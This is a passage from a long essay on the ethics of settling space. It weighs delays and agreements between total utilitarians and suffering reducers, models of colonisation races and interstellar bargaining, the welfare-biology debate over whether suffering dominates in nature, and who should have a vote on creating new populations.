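Making humanity safe may require irreversible decisions about global government, human enhancement or space settlement before the reflection meant to inform those decisions has taken place.

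In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion Stefan Schubert started in 2021, one commenter's reply is to allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answers that, given unlimited resources, perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible. That is a good objection to using reversibility as a general rule, but some changes are clearly irreversible. For example, nobody could remove microbes that had already spread across a planet around another star.

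Others point out that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change, and that many people today dislike change. This makes a long pause seem more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would settle into it. Another commenter agrees that endless reflection would be bad but prefers it to some alternatives, such as economic competition reshaping minds until little of what we value remains.

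A commenter who sides with Hanson points to the danger of staying in one place. If most of the remaining risks are local, spreading to other stars would reduce them, and people who waited on Earth would face more risk each year. Over a million-year pause, that extra risk could add up to a very large loss.

Most of these objections are much weaker against a pause limited to settling other stars. Hanson allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times". One commenter thinks people could not realistically hold back treatments for ageing, which everyone wants for themselves, but could delay technologies that are very expensive and have no obvious selfish use. Interstellar ships for settlers fit that description today, though small probes full of microbes may soon be cheap.

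### Thinking on the way

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), a writer who uses the name Larks argues that a pause could make people worse at moral thinking. People who misunderstand the world do badly in war and trade. Without such pressures, Larks expects ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or because it is risky to reject them. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they would use moral arguments as weapons. Larks notes that Japan closed itself to most of the world for centuries, and knows of no great advance it made in that time.

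One closed country is weak evidence, and pressure from war and trade hasn't always improved people's morals. For example, traders who understood the world well still ran the slave trade. But the worry is serious enough to count against a pause that stops economic growth altogether, and Larks would rather reflect while expanding.

For suffering reducers, that may be too late to affect the first settlements. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Kao suggests that settlers could reflect during journeys that last thousands of years or more. People on Earth could also keep thinking and send their conclusions after the ships. If a ship travelled at half the speed of light, a message sent 1,000 years after its departure would reach it 2,000 years after departure. At 99% of the speed of light, the message would reach the ship 100,000 years after departure, by which time the ship could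 have crossed the Milky Way.

This would work better for distant galaxies than for nearby stars. Ships could leave at once, so that few galaxies were lost, but create sentient beings only after receiving permission. Total utilitarians who are patient about when people live would give up very little. Suffering reducers would take a much bigger risk, because they would have to trust distant crews or machines to obey if permission were refused.

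### What a deal would have to specify

*The Long (Self-)Correction* raises an objection to proposals for pausing AI development: "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The same objection applies to using the long reflection as the basis for a deal. Its supporters suggest lengths from centuries to a million years, and they haven't agreed what happens if nobody can answer its question of what has value. People with opposed values can trade over a delay only if they settle how long it lasts, what question it is meant to answer, and what happens by default when time runs out.

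The pause should end on a fixed date unless both sides agree to extend it. A small group could then block an extension, but it could not do what Hanson feared and keep the pause going forever. If humanity were safe, total utilitarians would hardly care whether the pause lasted 100 years or 10,000, but people hoping to see other stars themselves would. Suffering reducers shouldn't give up much for extra centuries either, unless researchers need the time.

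A delay should be tied to a specific question, such as whether tests can show that fewer than one in a trillion digital minds of a given design will suffer. "What has value?" is too broad, because the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has answered it. They should also agree beforehand who will judge the evidence and what each answer would lead to. For instance, settlers could create a large population under a cap if the tests show that suffering is this rare, and the cap would be much lower if they don't. Waiting isn't worthwhile if no answer would change what either side does. Soryl and Sandberg's moratorium on seeding planets has a question to answer but no end date.

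Suppose that unrestricted settlement is worth 100 to the growth side and 0 to suffering reducers, and that a permanent ban is worth 0 to the growth side and 100 to suffering reducers. Suppose also that researchers develop safeguards, and that settlement with these safeguards is worth 90 to the growth side and 60 to suffering reducers. If a permanent ban is the default when time runs out, suffering reducers can get 100 instead of 60 by refusing to accept any evidence until then. If the default is unrestricted settlement, the growth side can get 100 instead of 90 in the same way.

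An intermediate default removes this temptation. For example, settlers might be free to use half the reachable galaxies as they liked but have to leave the other half empty. If both sides' values are linear in resources, this default is worth 50 to each, so both would rather agree on the safeguards. The default also affects how much each side spends on research during the pause, since a side that expects to do well when time runs out has little reason to help find the answer.

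## Would competition override an agreement to hold back?

An agreement to pause settlement, or to settle only with safeguards, restrains only the groups that keep it. If one group breaks it and takes the galaxies the others left alone, the others may have given up most of the future for nothing. Even if nobody breaks the agreement, groups that care less about suffering might expand slightly faster and end up owning almost everything.

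### A wildfire in the commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks what colonists would be like after spreading through space for a very long time. In his model, ships called seeds land at an oasis, such as a star, grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumes that colonies want different things, or come to want them, and are free to pursue them.

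The colonists at the front will then be those who do whatever it takes to stay there. If they could keep their place and still grow in number, some of them could accept slower growth to launch sooner or fly farther, and eventually their descendants would be the new front. This stops only when colonists have no growth left to give up for speed. At a stable front, on average just one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to start a new colony. If each colony launches a million seeds, an average of 999,999 fail, which would matter a great deal to suffering reducers if the seeds' computers could feel.

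Hanson compares the colonisation front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but still want what their ancestors wanted try to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

In 2004, Bostrom raised a related worry that human evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent beings while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Minds that spend time on friendship, music or play have less time for work and for copying themselves, so minds without such interests could come to outnumber them.

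Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, applies this kind of reasoning to suffering. His "disvalue penalty" measures how heavily an agent weighs the harm its expansion causes against what it hopes to gain. Agents with a high penalty reject some ways of expanding and spend time and resources making the others safer. An agent indifferent to suffering has a penalty of zero and does neither. Buhler therefore expects indifferent groups to win races for space and indifferent factions to gain influence within each group, which he calls the "upside-focused colonist curse".

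The curse may be weak. The EA Forum's short entry *Upside-focused Colonist Curse* leaves open whether the effect would be significant compared with other influences on settlers' values. Much depends on how well painless alternatives perform. If only algorithms that suffer can design fast ships, people who refuse to use them will never have fast ships. If a painless algorithm does the same job 0.1% more slowly, those people will be only slightly delayed, though even a slight delay can lose a race.

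### Four days late

Suppose that two groups leave the same place at the same time, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it. The indifferent group flies at speed *v* and the careful group at *v*(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the fraction of its speed that it loses by being careful. The careful group reaches a galaxy at distance *d* after *d*/(*v*(1 − *ε*)) years, which is always later than the indifferent group's *d*/*v*, so it gains no new galaxies however small *ε* is. If both fly at close to the speed of light and *ε* is one in a trillion, the careful group reaches a galaxy 10 billion light years away about four days after the indifferent group.

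A group can also lose ground through slower growth, without losing any race. If it grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival, its size relative to the rival's after *t* years is *e*^(−0.001*t*) times what it was at the start. After 10,000 years, that ratio has shrunk by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A careful group that started with 99% of the combined total would then have less than 0.5%.

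Both models are probably harsher than a real contest would be. The growth model assumes room to grow for 10,000 years. Suppose instead that the faster group grows at a rate *g* until it is *R* times its original size, and that the slower group's rate is lower by *δ*. The slower group's relative size then falls by a factor of *R*^(*δ*/*g*). If the faster group grows by 2% a year and the slower group by 1.9%, and the faster group has room to become ten billion times larger, it reaches that size in about 1,150 years, and the slower group's relative size falls by a factor of only about three. But if the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the same gap compounds for ten times as long, and the factor is 100,000.

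The race model depends on the groups starting from exactly the same place. If they start a distance *D* apart, the careful group reaches some places first because they are closer to its home. For small *ε*, and ignoring the expansion of space, these places fill a sphere of radius about *D*/(2*ε*).

| Distance between starting points | Careful group is slower by | Radius of the region it reaches first |
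|---|---|---|
| None | Any amount | None |
| 10 light years | 1% | 500 light years |
| 10 light years | One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |
| 1 billion light years | 1% | 50 billion light years |

No ship that leaves today can reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. In the last two rows, the careful group gets close to half of everything within reach because the faster group runs out of reachable space before it can surround its rival.

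### Expand first, be kind later

Carl Shulman compares settlers who want to create rich, happy lives with rivals who only want to spread. He thinks the two would be almost equally fast. A probe needs an enormous memory for navigation, engineering and the AI that runs it. Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add a billionth to that memory. Since memory is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by about a trillionth. Alternatively, the probe could follow orders sent after it.

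The race model gives a four-day delay, but real journeys also involve luck. If dust impacts and other accidents made the gap between the two groups' arrival times vary with a standard deviation of ten years, the settlers who want happy lives would reach 49.96% of the galaxies first.

They would expand at nearly full speed and create happy lives only when few galaxies are left to win. They might burn a lot of resources early on, as Hanson's colonists do, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. Shulman thinks machines could be patient enough for this because they can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their aims would change far less than animals' aims do. Tomasik's doubt that learning machines can keep the same goals for billions of years applies here too.

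The number of generations also matters, because somebody in each new colony could change the plan. Settlers who stop every 10 light years need a billion stops to cross 10 billion light years. But Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue, in a paper discussed in the forum post *Relativistic Colonization*, that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to the galaxy's stars. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts this kind of expansion with Hanson's, in which settlers make short hops and can evolve over many generations. The paper adds that direct settlement isn't designed for maximum speed, so competition among the settlers might still push them towards other strategies.

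Caution also delays settlers much less when they make fewer stops. Suppose careful settlers spend an extra year at every stop testing whether their new machines can suffer. If they stop every 10 light years and fly at close to the speed of light, they travel about 9% more slowly. If they test for a year and then fly 10 billion light years without stopping, the test lengthens their journey by about one part in ten billion.

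### What patience cannot save

Buhler doubts that settlers can put off their concern for suffering until the race is over, because nobody can go back and prevent agony that has already happened. Rivals may fight on the way, and some may find suffering useful, for example as a threat. Total utilitarians, by contrast, can postpone creating happy lives.

People who want to reduce suffering might still have to race for galaxies, because a galaxy stays empty only if somebody keeps other settlers out. If winning the race would put 10⁹ minds in agony, but leaving the galaxies to indifferent settlers would do this to 10¹¹, someone who counts only suffering should join the race. The race itself might create few suffering minds, since probes and factories need fuel, shielding and engines more than they need minds. But someone who thinks it is wrong to create beings who will suffer, even to prevent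 more suffering elsewhere, could not accept this reasoning.

Hanson's wildfire would be a disaster for total utilitarians, because the colonists would burn resources that could have supported happy lives. Suffering reducers might not mind if the machines burning the resources felt nothing.

Shulman's reply is therefore a better defense of an agreement about what settlers do when they arrive than of an agreement to wait, because a group that races first and applies its values later may keep those values but has already failed to wait.

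How much a group gains by breaking a pause depends on how fast its ships are. Suppose it secretly launches at 99% of the speed of light, and the others notice and launch a year later at 99.1%. The later ships still arrive first at anything more than about 1,000 light years away. But if the first group's ships travel at 99.9999% of the speed of light, nobody who leaves a year later can overtake them within a million light years, and the Milky Way is only 100,000 light years across. A pause is therefore safer while engineers are still making large improvements to ships. Once ships are close to the speed of light, a group that leaves a year early could reach the whole galaxy first.

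### Who controls the launch

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes colonists who race because nobody can stop them and because landing first gives them ownership. Settlers who shared a government or a set of property rules might behave very differently, and Hanson lists both kinds of coordination among the things his paper leaves out. He says that the personalities of our descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

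Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution is a singleton, his term for a single authority at the highest level that can prevent such competition. To enforce a pause, it would only have to control every site from which someone could launch an interstellar ship. Without a singleton, each new group that can launch makes the agreement less likely to hold. If 100 groups can launch and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking the pause in a given century, the chance that all of them keep it for that century is 37%.

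Controlling launches takes much less power than stopping all irreversible change, which is what Hanson feared the long reflection would require. Giving one body this power would still be dangerous, since whoever controlled that body could launch first. The body also couldn't bind aliens, but they would probably start from very far away, and the table shows that a careful group loses less to rivals that start farther away.

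People could also agree on who owns which galaxies before anyone leaves. If everyone respects the allocation, nobody gains by arriving first, and a careful group can take as long as it likes to reach its own galaxies. It can also grow more slowly than its neighbours without losing territory. Whether the allocation would last depends on how easy it is to defend a star. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if defence is much easier than attack, the initial distribution could last indefinitely, changed only by trades and gifts.

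Easy defence would also prevent the rightful owners of a galaxy from removing a group that had landed there first. So the rules have to stop unauthorised ships from leaving, or at least from landing. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses surveillance of every probe for this sort of reason. Even if nobody can conquer their neighbours, people might waste vast resources racing for unclaimed stars. According to the essay, the scale of this waste is unclear because nobody knows whether settlers could quickly turn most of a star's energy into speed.

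Arriving first also matters less if the first arrivals don't stay. In Hanson's model, the front takes only the resources that allow rapid growth, and a slower wave might follow to use the rest. If the slower wave travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). The resources left behind might be what patient settlers want, since a star's light is useful even if the equipment to collect it takes a long time to build. Hanson admits that he has not worked out how slower colonists with different aims would behave.

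### One round every 110 million years

On Earth, people can renegotiate a bad agreement within weeks. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. Representatives from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive as radio signals, and their decision would take another 55 million to travel back. If the supercluster held together for 10¹² years, there would be time for about 10,000 rounds, or fewer given the expansion of space. Galaxies could send new representatives before the old ones returned, but the new group would have learned little since the last one left.

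Power is less of a problem than time. Tomasik cites an estimate that someone could detect a signal with an effective power of 22 terawatts from 720 light years away. The range grows with the square root of the power, so a signal would need about 130 billion terawatts, or about 0.03% of the Sun's output, to cross 55 million light years in one go. A chain of relay stations would need far less.

Repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, because anyone who cheats can expect the others to retaliate. Over these distances, retaliation comes very late. Suppose each party gets 3 per round when both are honest, 5 for cheating an honest partner, and 1 when both cheat. If one act of cheating ends all trust, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Honesty is the better choice only if the next round counts for at least half as much as this one. When a round takes 110 million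 years, a party fails this test if its yearly chance of dying out or changing its aims is above about one in 160 million. Within the Milky Way, where a round takes about 100,000 years, that chance can be as high as one in 144,000. A group with a one-in-a-million chance each year of abandoning its goals could therefore keep a bargain with the rest of the galaxy, but not with the far side of the supercluster.

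It is also difficult to verify what distant settlers do. The congress could send inspectors home with the representatives, but the settlers there might destroy the inspectors and report that all was well. Tomasik doubts that the settlers could prove at the next session that they had left the inspectors alone. He suggests mixing the factions within every galaxy, but this would help only until one faction eliminated the others there, and police from another galaxy would arrive millions of years later.

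For these reasons, Tomasik thinks the deal would be easiest to make before the first self-replicating probes leave. *Space governance*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises a similar concern about settlement near Earth. It warns that if groups rush to settle beyond Earth independently, humanity could find it far harder to agree on anything, including a period of reflection.

### Dividing the map or agreeing on the cargo

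Tomasik suggests two kinds of deal that people could make before launch. They could give each faction its own part of the universe, or agree on a single payload for every probe.

Dividing territory lets each faction create what it thinks best, without having to compromise on every world. But suffering reducers would gain little unless the other factions accepted limits in their own regions too. Every faction would also be tempted to settle beyond its border, and its neighbours might not notice for millions of years.

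A common payload removes much of the reason to race, because it hardly matters whose probe lands first if every probe will create the same mix of happy minds, safeguards and empty worlds. Tomasik points out that it would also stop factions from cheating by colonising more than their share. Verification would also be easier, since inspectors could check the payload in the factory, where all the factions can watch, instead of trying to monitor 20 billion galaxies.

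But a mistake does much more harm if every probe carries the same payload. If one faction's digital minds turn out to suffer, they will suffer in every galaxy the probes reach, whereas dividing the territory between factions might confine the harm to one region. The probes also have to keep to the agreement after they land, and nobody nearby would have different instructions or a reason to correct them.

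The two remedies can be combined. Factions could divide the galaxies but give every probe the same enforcement system, which would stop settlers from leaving their region or exceeding a cap on suffering. Total utilitarians could then fill their galaxies with happy minds, while suffering reducers kept some galaxies empty and had suffering capped in all the others. This works only if the enforcement system is harder to change than the settlers' own plans. A careful faction would also want a way to correct the system, but a rival could use it to switch the system off.

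### When selection wins

Selection is most likely to defeat an agreement when the first to land gains lasting ownership, when caution slows a group enough to outweigh luck and differences in starting position, and when no authority controls all the launches. If any of these conditions is missing, a careful group has a reasonable chance of keeping a share of the future. But a pause needs more protection. It can fail even if caution doesn't slow ships at all, because a group that waits has none on the way.

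People can influence who controls the launches and what rights come with landing first, though perhaps only for a limited time, but they can't choose how far apart civilisations begin or the maximum speed of ships. The essay *How to make the future better* warns that the race could be decided before anyone leaves the solar system. A country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources near the Sun, perhaps including a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, and outgrow everyone else without a war. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers widespread space settlement fairly likely within our lifetimes. If so, an agreement about distant galaxies may have to begin with rules about asteroids and solar panels, made while several groups still have enough power to insist on them.

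## What welfare science could settle, and what it could not

Groups that bargain before the first ships leave will have to decide what to allow while knowing very little about which beings suffer and how badly. In the 1990s, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science that would find out. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, defines an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering. If *f*(*t*) is how the animal feels at time *t*, positive when it feels good and negative when it feels bad, its welfare over a lifetime is

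∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Ng argues that this is a matter of fact. Only one person feels a toothache, but it is still true that the tooth hurts. Whether anyone should do something about it is a separate question that we cannot answer by measurement.

### Why Ng expected suffering to predominate

Ng argues that most animals, like the bullfrogs in Sivula's example, die before they can breed. He thinks such short lives are probably bad for the animals.

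He illustrates this with an adult that has ten young, three of which survive. If a survivor's life scores 2 and a short life scores −1, the total is 2 × 3 − 7 = −1. But if a short life scores −0.5, the total is +2.5. Even if we know how many young die, we can't work out whether the total is positive without knowing how bad a short life is.

In his other argument, feelings evolved because pleasure rewards an animal for doing what helps it reproduce and pain punishes it for failing. Both use energy and other resources, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Ng assumed that pleasure and pain use similar amounts. From these assumptions he derived what he called the Buddhist Premise, that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment.

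### The correction

The derivation contains a mistake, which Groff and Ng (2019) correct in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* In the model, *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. Natural selection makes the gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels as large as it can within a fixed budget. An animal pays only for the feeling it actually has, so if *C*ₑ is the cost of the pleasure and *C*ₛ the cost of the pain, the average cost per animal is

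*M* = (*C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ)/(*n* + 1).

When failure is nine times as common as success, a given amount of pain at failure uses nine times as much of an animal's resources on average as the same amount of pleasure at success. Selection therefore favours milder pain. More animals suffer, but each suffers less, so total suffering could rise or fall.

Suppose that devoting resources *C* to either enjoyment or suffering produces an amount *g*(*C*) of it. Ng thought that suffering had to predominate if *g* flattens out as *C* rises. In the corrected model, this is guaranteed only if the *square* of *g* flattens out too. Groff, in a talk with the same title as the paper, says we have no real intuition about whether to expect the square to flatten out.

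As an illustration, Groff and Ng use *g*(*C*) = ln(*αC* + 1), where *α* sets how much feeling a unit of resources produces. With *n* failures per success and *K* defined as (*αM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2, each success brings enjoyment of ln *K* and each failure brings suffering of ln(*K*/*n*). When *n* = 9 and *αM* = 1, a success brings enjoyment of 2.3 and the nine failures bring total suffering of 0.95. When *αM* = 9 instead, the enjoyment is 3.9 and the total suffering is 15.4.

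Nobody knows the value of *αM* for any animal, or even exactly what it would mean to measure it. A higher death rate can raise or lower average welfare. With *αM* = 1, average welfare rises from zero to 0.14 as failures per success increase from one to four, then falls to 0.04 at 99.

The correction removes a proof that suffering predominates, but it does not show that enjoyment does. It also does not refute Ng's argument about early death, though Groff thinks it gives a reason to doubt that argument, because if a painful death is almost certain, making it hurt a lot has little evolutionary benefit.

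*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) finds this plausible for adult mayflies, which live only a day or two and so gain little from protecting their legs. But a sea turtle that survives its first weeks may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Most hatchlings die, but every turtle that breeds survived those weeks and benefited from feeling pain early. The essay also points out that hunger has to stay unpleasant even when it is common, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Pain from parasites or arthritis may continue because evolution has no easy way to switch it off.

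The essay also argues that animals are adapted to particular conditions and that most changes to those conditions make their lives worse. If so, animals that settlers brought to Mars would probably be worse off at first than their relatives on Earth.

A commenter on Groff's summary, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, argues in the other direction that good experiences may be repeated more often than bad ones, because animals return to what they enjoy and avoid what hurt them. All of these arguments are inferences about what evolution would tend to do. Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, thinks scientists have too little data to test the model and should use it to suggest what to study.

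### What scientists have measured

Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenged the pessimists in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023). According to Veit's *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025), they argued that no empirical evidence supports the common assumption that wild animals lead lives of terrible suffering. They didn't claim that wild lives are wonderful. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* considers the arguments for positive welfare weak and says they justify uncertainty at best. Browning and Veit similarly concluded that the debate needs much more data.

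Existing data mostly concern particular feelings at particular moments. Scientists can't observe an animal's feelings directly, so they infer them from its choices, calls, facial expressions and hormones, and from similarities between its brain and ours. In one experiment that Veit describes, hens that could see food under a transparent cover but not reach it became frustrated and sometimes aggressive. This is good evidence that hens can be frustrated, but weak evidence about whether a hen's life is good overall, and even weaker evidence about a wild bird's.

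To estimate an animal's lifetime welfare from such findings, scientists would need to know when in its development it begins to feel, how long it is likely to live, how often it has each kind of experience, and how much each one matters to it. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) lists questions like these and warns that research may never remove all the uncertainty. A report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also quotes a review which found that animal welfare science has concentrated on negative experiences. Evidence of happiness in animals may therefore be scarce partly because scientists have rarely looked for it.

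### Detecting suffering in machines

Much of the evidence about animals has no equivalent for digital minds. A hen has a nervous system like ours and shares ancestors with us, so similar behaviour probably has similar causes. A computer program has no such nervous system or ancestry, and one trained on human writing could describe grief convincingly without feeling any.

Ng's rule for identifying conscious animals may not work for machines. He proposed that a species is conscious if its behaviour is flexible and not fully programmed by its genes, because he found it hard to imagine an unconscious organism making flexible choices. Machines now make flexible choices in many situations, so either some of them are conscious or flexibility is a poor test outside biology. Ng also warned that learning alone does not prove consciousness, since chess programs learn and so, to some extent, does a frog's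 spinal cord when it is cut off from the brain.

Researchers can instead look inside the machine for the kinds of processing that theories of consciousness require, but the theories disagree. Under one theory, a system is conscious if it broadcasts information to many specialised processes at once, which a computer could do. Others require a living body that has to keep itself alive. Engineers could know every detail of a program and still not know whether it feels anything, so this kind of assessment gives a probability that depends on how much the assessor trusts each theory. The figures in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey are also expert opinions, and no one has detected a digital mind.

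Even a conscious machine might not be able to suffer. Ng distinguishes beings that only perceive from beings whose experiences feel good or bad. A machine might see red without liking or disliking it. To find the error rate in a population of digital minds, testers would have to know whether the minds experience anything, whether any of it feels bad, and how bad it is. Asking the minds may not help because, as Forethought points out, builders could design them never to complain.

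Unlike biologists, testers could record everything a digital mind computes, copy the mind, and run it again with one process changed. If its reports of distress changed with that process, they would know that the reports describe something inside it. They would still need a theory to determine whether what the reports describe is painful.

### A perfect readout

Suppose somebody solved all these problems and built an instrument that measured the intensity and duration of every experience, in every being on Earth and in every computer. It would end several of the disputes about new populations. Everyone would know whether beetles, bacteria and trees feel anything, whether a robot wolf suffers when it falls, and whether Tomasik's suffering subroutines exist. Testers could count the suffering digital minds instead of estimating an error rate, and both sides could check whether builders kept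 to a cap.

The instrument would measure only what beings are feeling now, so it couldn't predict what will evolve on a seeded planet in 500 million years. If animals in very different habitats on Earth had a similar balance of pleasure and pain, that would be some evidence about other planets, though the similarity might be inherited from the common ancestor of all Earth's animals.

Measuring intensity with the instrument would also be difficult. In a comment on Groff's summary, Tomasik says that comparing the intensities of pain and pleasure involves value judgements unless someone defines both very concretely. For example, suppose that a pain is 20 just-noticeable steps below neutral and a pleasure is 20 steps above it, but the animal would give up ten minutes of the pleasure to avoid one minute of the pain. The two are equally intense if measured in steps, but the pain is ten times as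 intense if measured by the trade-off. Two classical utilitarians could therefore see the same readout and disagree about how much the pain counts against the pleasure.

To avoid this difficulty, we can assume that the instrument only describes each experience. Suppose it shows that, of 1,000 fish hatched in a pond, 998 live for ten days in mild contentment and two live that way for three years, and that every fish then dies in two minutes of agony. Very few readers would say these lives are *mostly* pain, since even the short ones contain 7,200 minutes of contentment for each minute of agony. Whether the lives are good depends on how much contentment it takes to outweigh a minute of agony.

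| Minutes of contentment needed to make up for one minute of agony | A short life | A long life | The whole pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Good | Good | Good |
| 8,000 | Bad | Good | Good |
| 10,000 | Bad | Good | Bad |
| No amount is enough | Bad | Bad | Bad |

In the second row, 998 of the 1,000 lives are bad, but the two long lives contain enough contentment to make the pond's total positive. A total utilitarian with that exchange rate would approve of the pond, but someone who thinks one being's joy cannot compensate for another's agony would not, even though they agree on how good or bad each fish's life is.

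Tomasik says it will always be obvious to him that suffering dominates in nature, because he believes no pleasure felt by other beings, or at other moments, can outweigh unbearable suffering. He thinks most disagreement about the balance in nature comes from values rather than facts. The instrument could change his conclusion only by showing that wild animals hardly ever suffer unbearably.

The instrument would not settle whether non-existence is a loss. It would show nothing in an empty galaxy. Total utilitarians and people who think that adding happy lives is neutral already agree that nobody is there, but they disagree about whether that is a loss. The dispute over the wolves and the deer would also remain.

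### Would reflection settle the rest?

People might come to agree about these questions if they thought about them long enough, perhaps during a long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They think today's agreement about goods such as health and wealth is weak evidence that moral views will converge, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. They compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart.

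Their main argument is that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that neither logic nor the facts determine. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People with other views would also have to agree on which goods matter besides happiness, how to trade them off, and the exact rate at which extra goods lose value. The exchange rate between contentment and agony is another free parameter, as is the limit that some people put on the value of happiness.

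The method of reflection also requires people to decide how far to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from what they now believe. A suffering reducer who trusts the intuition that nothing makes up for torture will keep it and accept a more complicated theory. A total utilitarian may give up that intuition to keep a simpler theory, and neither will have made a mistake that the other could point out.

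This argument is strongest if there are no moral facts apart from what people would value on reflection. Moral realists, who think there are such facts, can reply that perhaps goodness is a quality of experiences themselves and anyone who has a good experience becomes directly aware of its value. If so, a better instrument that let people have the experiences, not just read about them, might lead everyone, including aliens and AIs, to the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the idea has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it.

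It seems most promising for the exchange rate, since a person who had felt both the fish's contentment and its agony would know much better what they were weighing. But their judgment might depend on when they made it, as with the week of torture followed by forty years of bliss, and the realist has to explain which judgment is correct.

The reply helps less with the other disputes. Somebody who experiences one fish's agony and then another's contentment has had both, whereas each fish has only its own, so the experiment turns a trade between lives into a trade within one life. The experiment also can't show what non-existence is like, because nobody can experience it. A realist could still hold that these questions have right answers, but people would need to find them by argument.

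Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might also be unable to have some of the best experiences without ceasing to be themselves, just as a bat can't understand human life and remain a bat. And people might ignore the truth after learning it, or avoid learning it if they expected it to demand too much of them.

Agreement after a long reflection wouldn't prove that the agreed view was true. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If one side became much more powerful during the reflection, the other might come to share its values under similar pressure.

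### Findings that would move each side

For wild animals, the most useful discovery might be the age at which they begin to feel. Suppose the fish in the pond felt nothing for their first ten days. The 998 short lives would then contain neither contentment nor agony. The two long lives would have nearly 800,000 minutes of contentment for each minute of agony, so the pond would be good at any exchange rate up to nearly 800,000, rather than about 8,800. Suffering reducers would care more that the number of agonising deaths had fallen from 1,000 to two. Many would still oppose creating the pond, but they would give up far less by accepting a deal that allowed it.

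A discovery about the fish's ordinary days could move total utilitarians the other way. If what looks like contentment is really constant hunger or fear, the pond contains almost no happiness to weigh against the deaths, and a total utilitarian should oppose it at any exchange rate between happiness and suffering. This discovery would matter less to people who already oppose the pond because of the agony.

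Owe would have to reconsider her ideal habitats if trees turned out to suffer. For people who want microbes on other planets, the only welfare finding that would matter much is that microbes feel something, and hardly anyone expects that.

With digital minds, total utilitarians should most want to know the error rate and how good the ordinary lives are. At the earlier exchange rate of a million happy lives to one suffering life, they would have to oppose the whole population if the error rate were one in a thousand. Suffering reducers should most want to know whether agony has a recognisable physical cause that engineers can leave out. If it does, and minds without it work just as well, people who object only to agony would have little reason left to object. Knutsson and Vinding would still see no reason to create the minds, because on their stricter view even a flawless life has no positive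 value.

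## Who speaks for beings who do not yet exist?

When people can't resolve a moral dispute by research or argument, they often vote on it. The natural electorate is everyone with a stake in the result. Fung and Gray (2024) write in *The All-Affected Principle* that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it.

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates the problem of who should have a say in a decision with Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes chose the site through their parliament. The Danes, who would have borne most of the harm from a serious accident, had almost no influence, and it seems clear that they should have had some. But the Danes already existed, while the members of a new population will exist only if the vote favours creating them.

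### An electorate that depends on the result

The philosopher David Miller thinks the all-affected principle is circular even for people who already exist. Suppose group X must choose between two policies, one that would harm group Y and one that would not affect it. The decision seems to affect Y only if X chooses the harmful policy, so nobody can tell whether Y deserves a vote until X has decided. Arrhenius replies that we should compare the possible outcomes. If Y would get −10 from one policy and 0 from the other, Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy X chooses, and should have a vote.

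Robert Goodin, a political theorist, accepts a much wider version of the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that a dollar or an hour spent on one project could always go to another, so almost anyone might gain or lose from almost any decision. Goodin concludes that, ideally, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything.

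Arrhenius's reply works because Y exists under both policies. For a being who might never exist, we have to compare a life with no life at all. If never existing counts as a welfare of 0, a being who would be happy has something at stake and should have a vote. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, the being has nothing at stake and so has no vote. The organisers therefore can't draw up the list of voters until they decide whether a happy being would lose anything by never existing, which is one of the main things the two sides disagree about.

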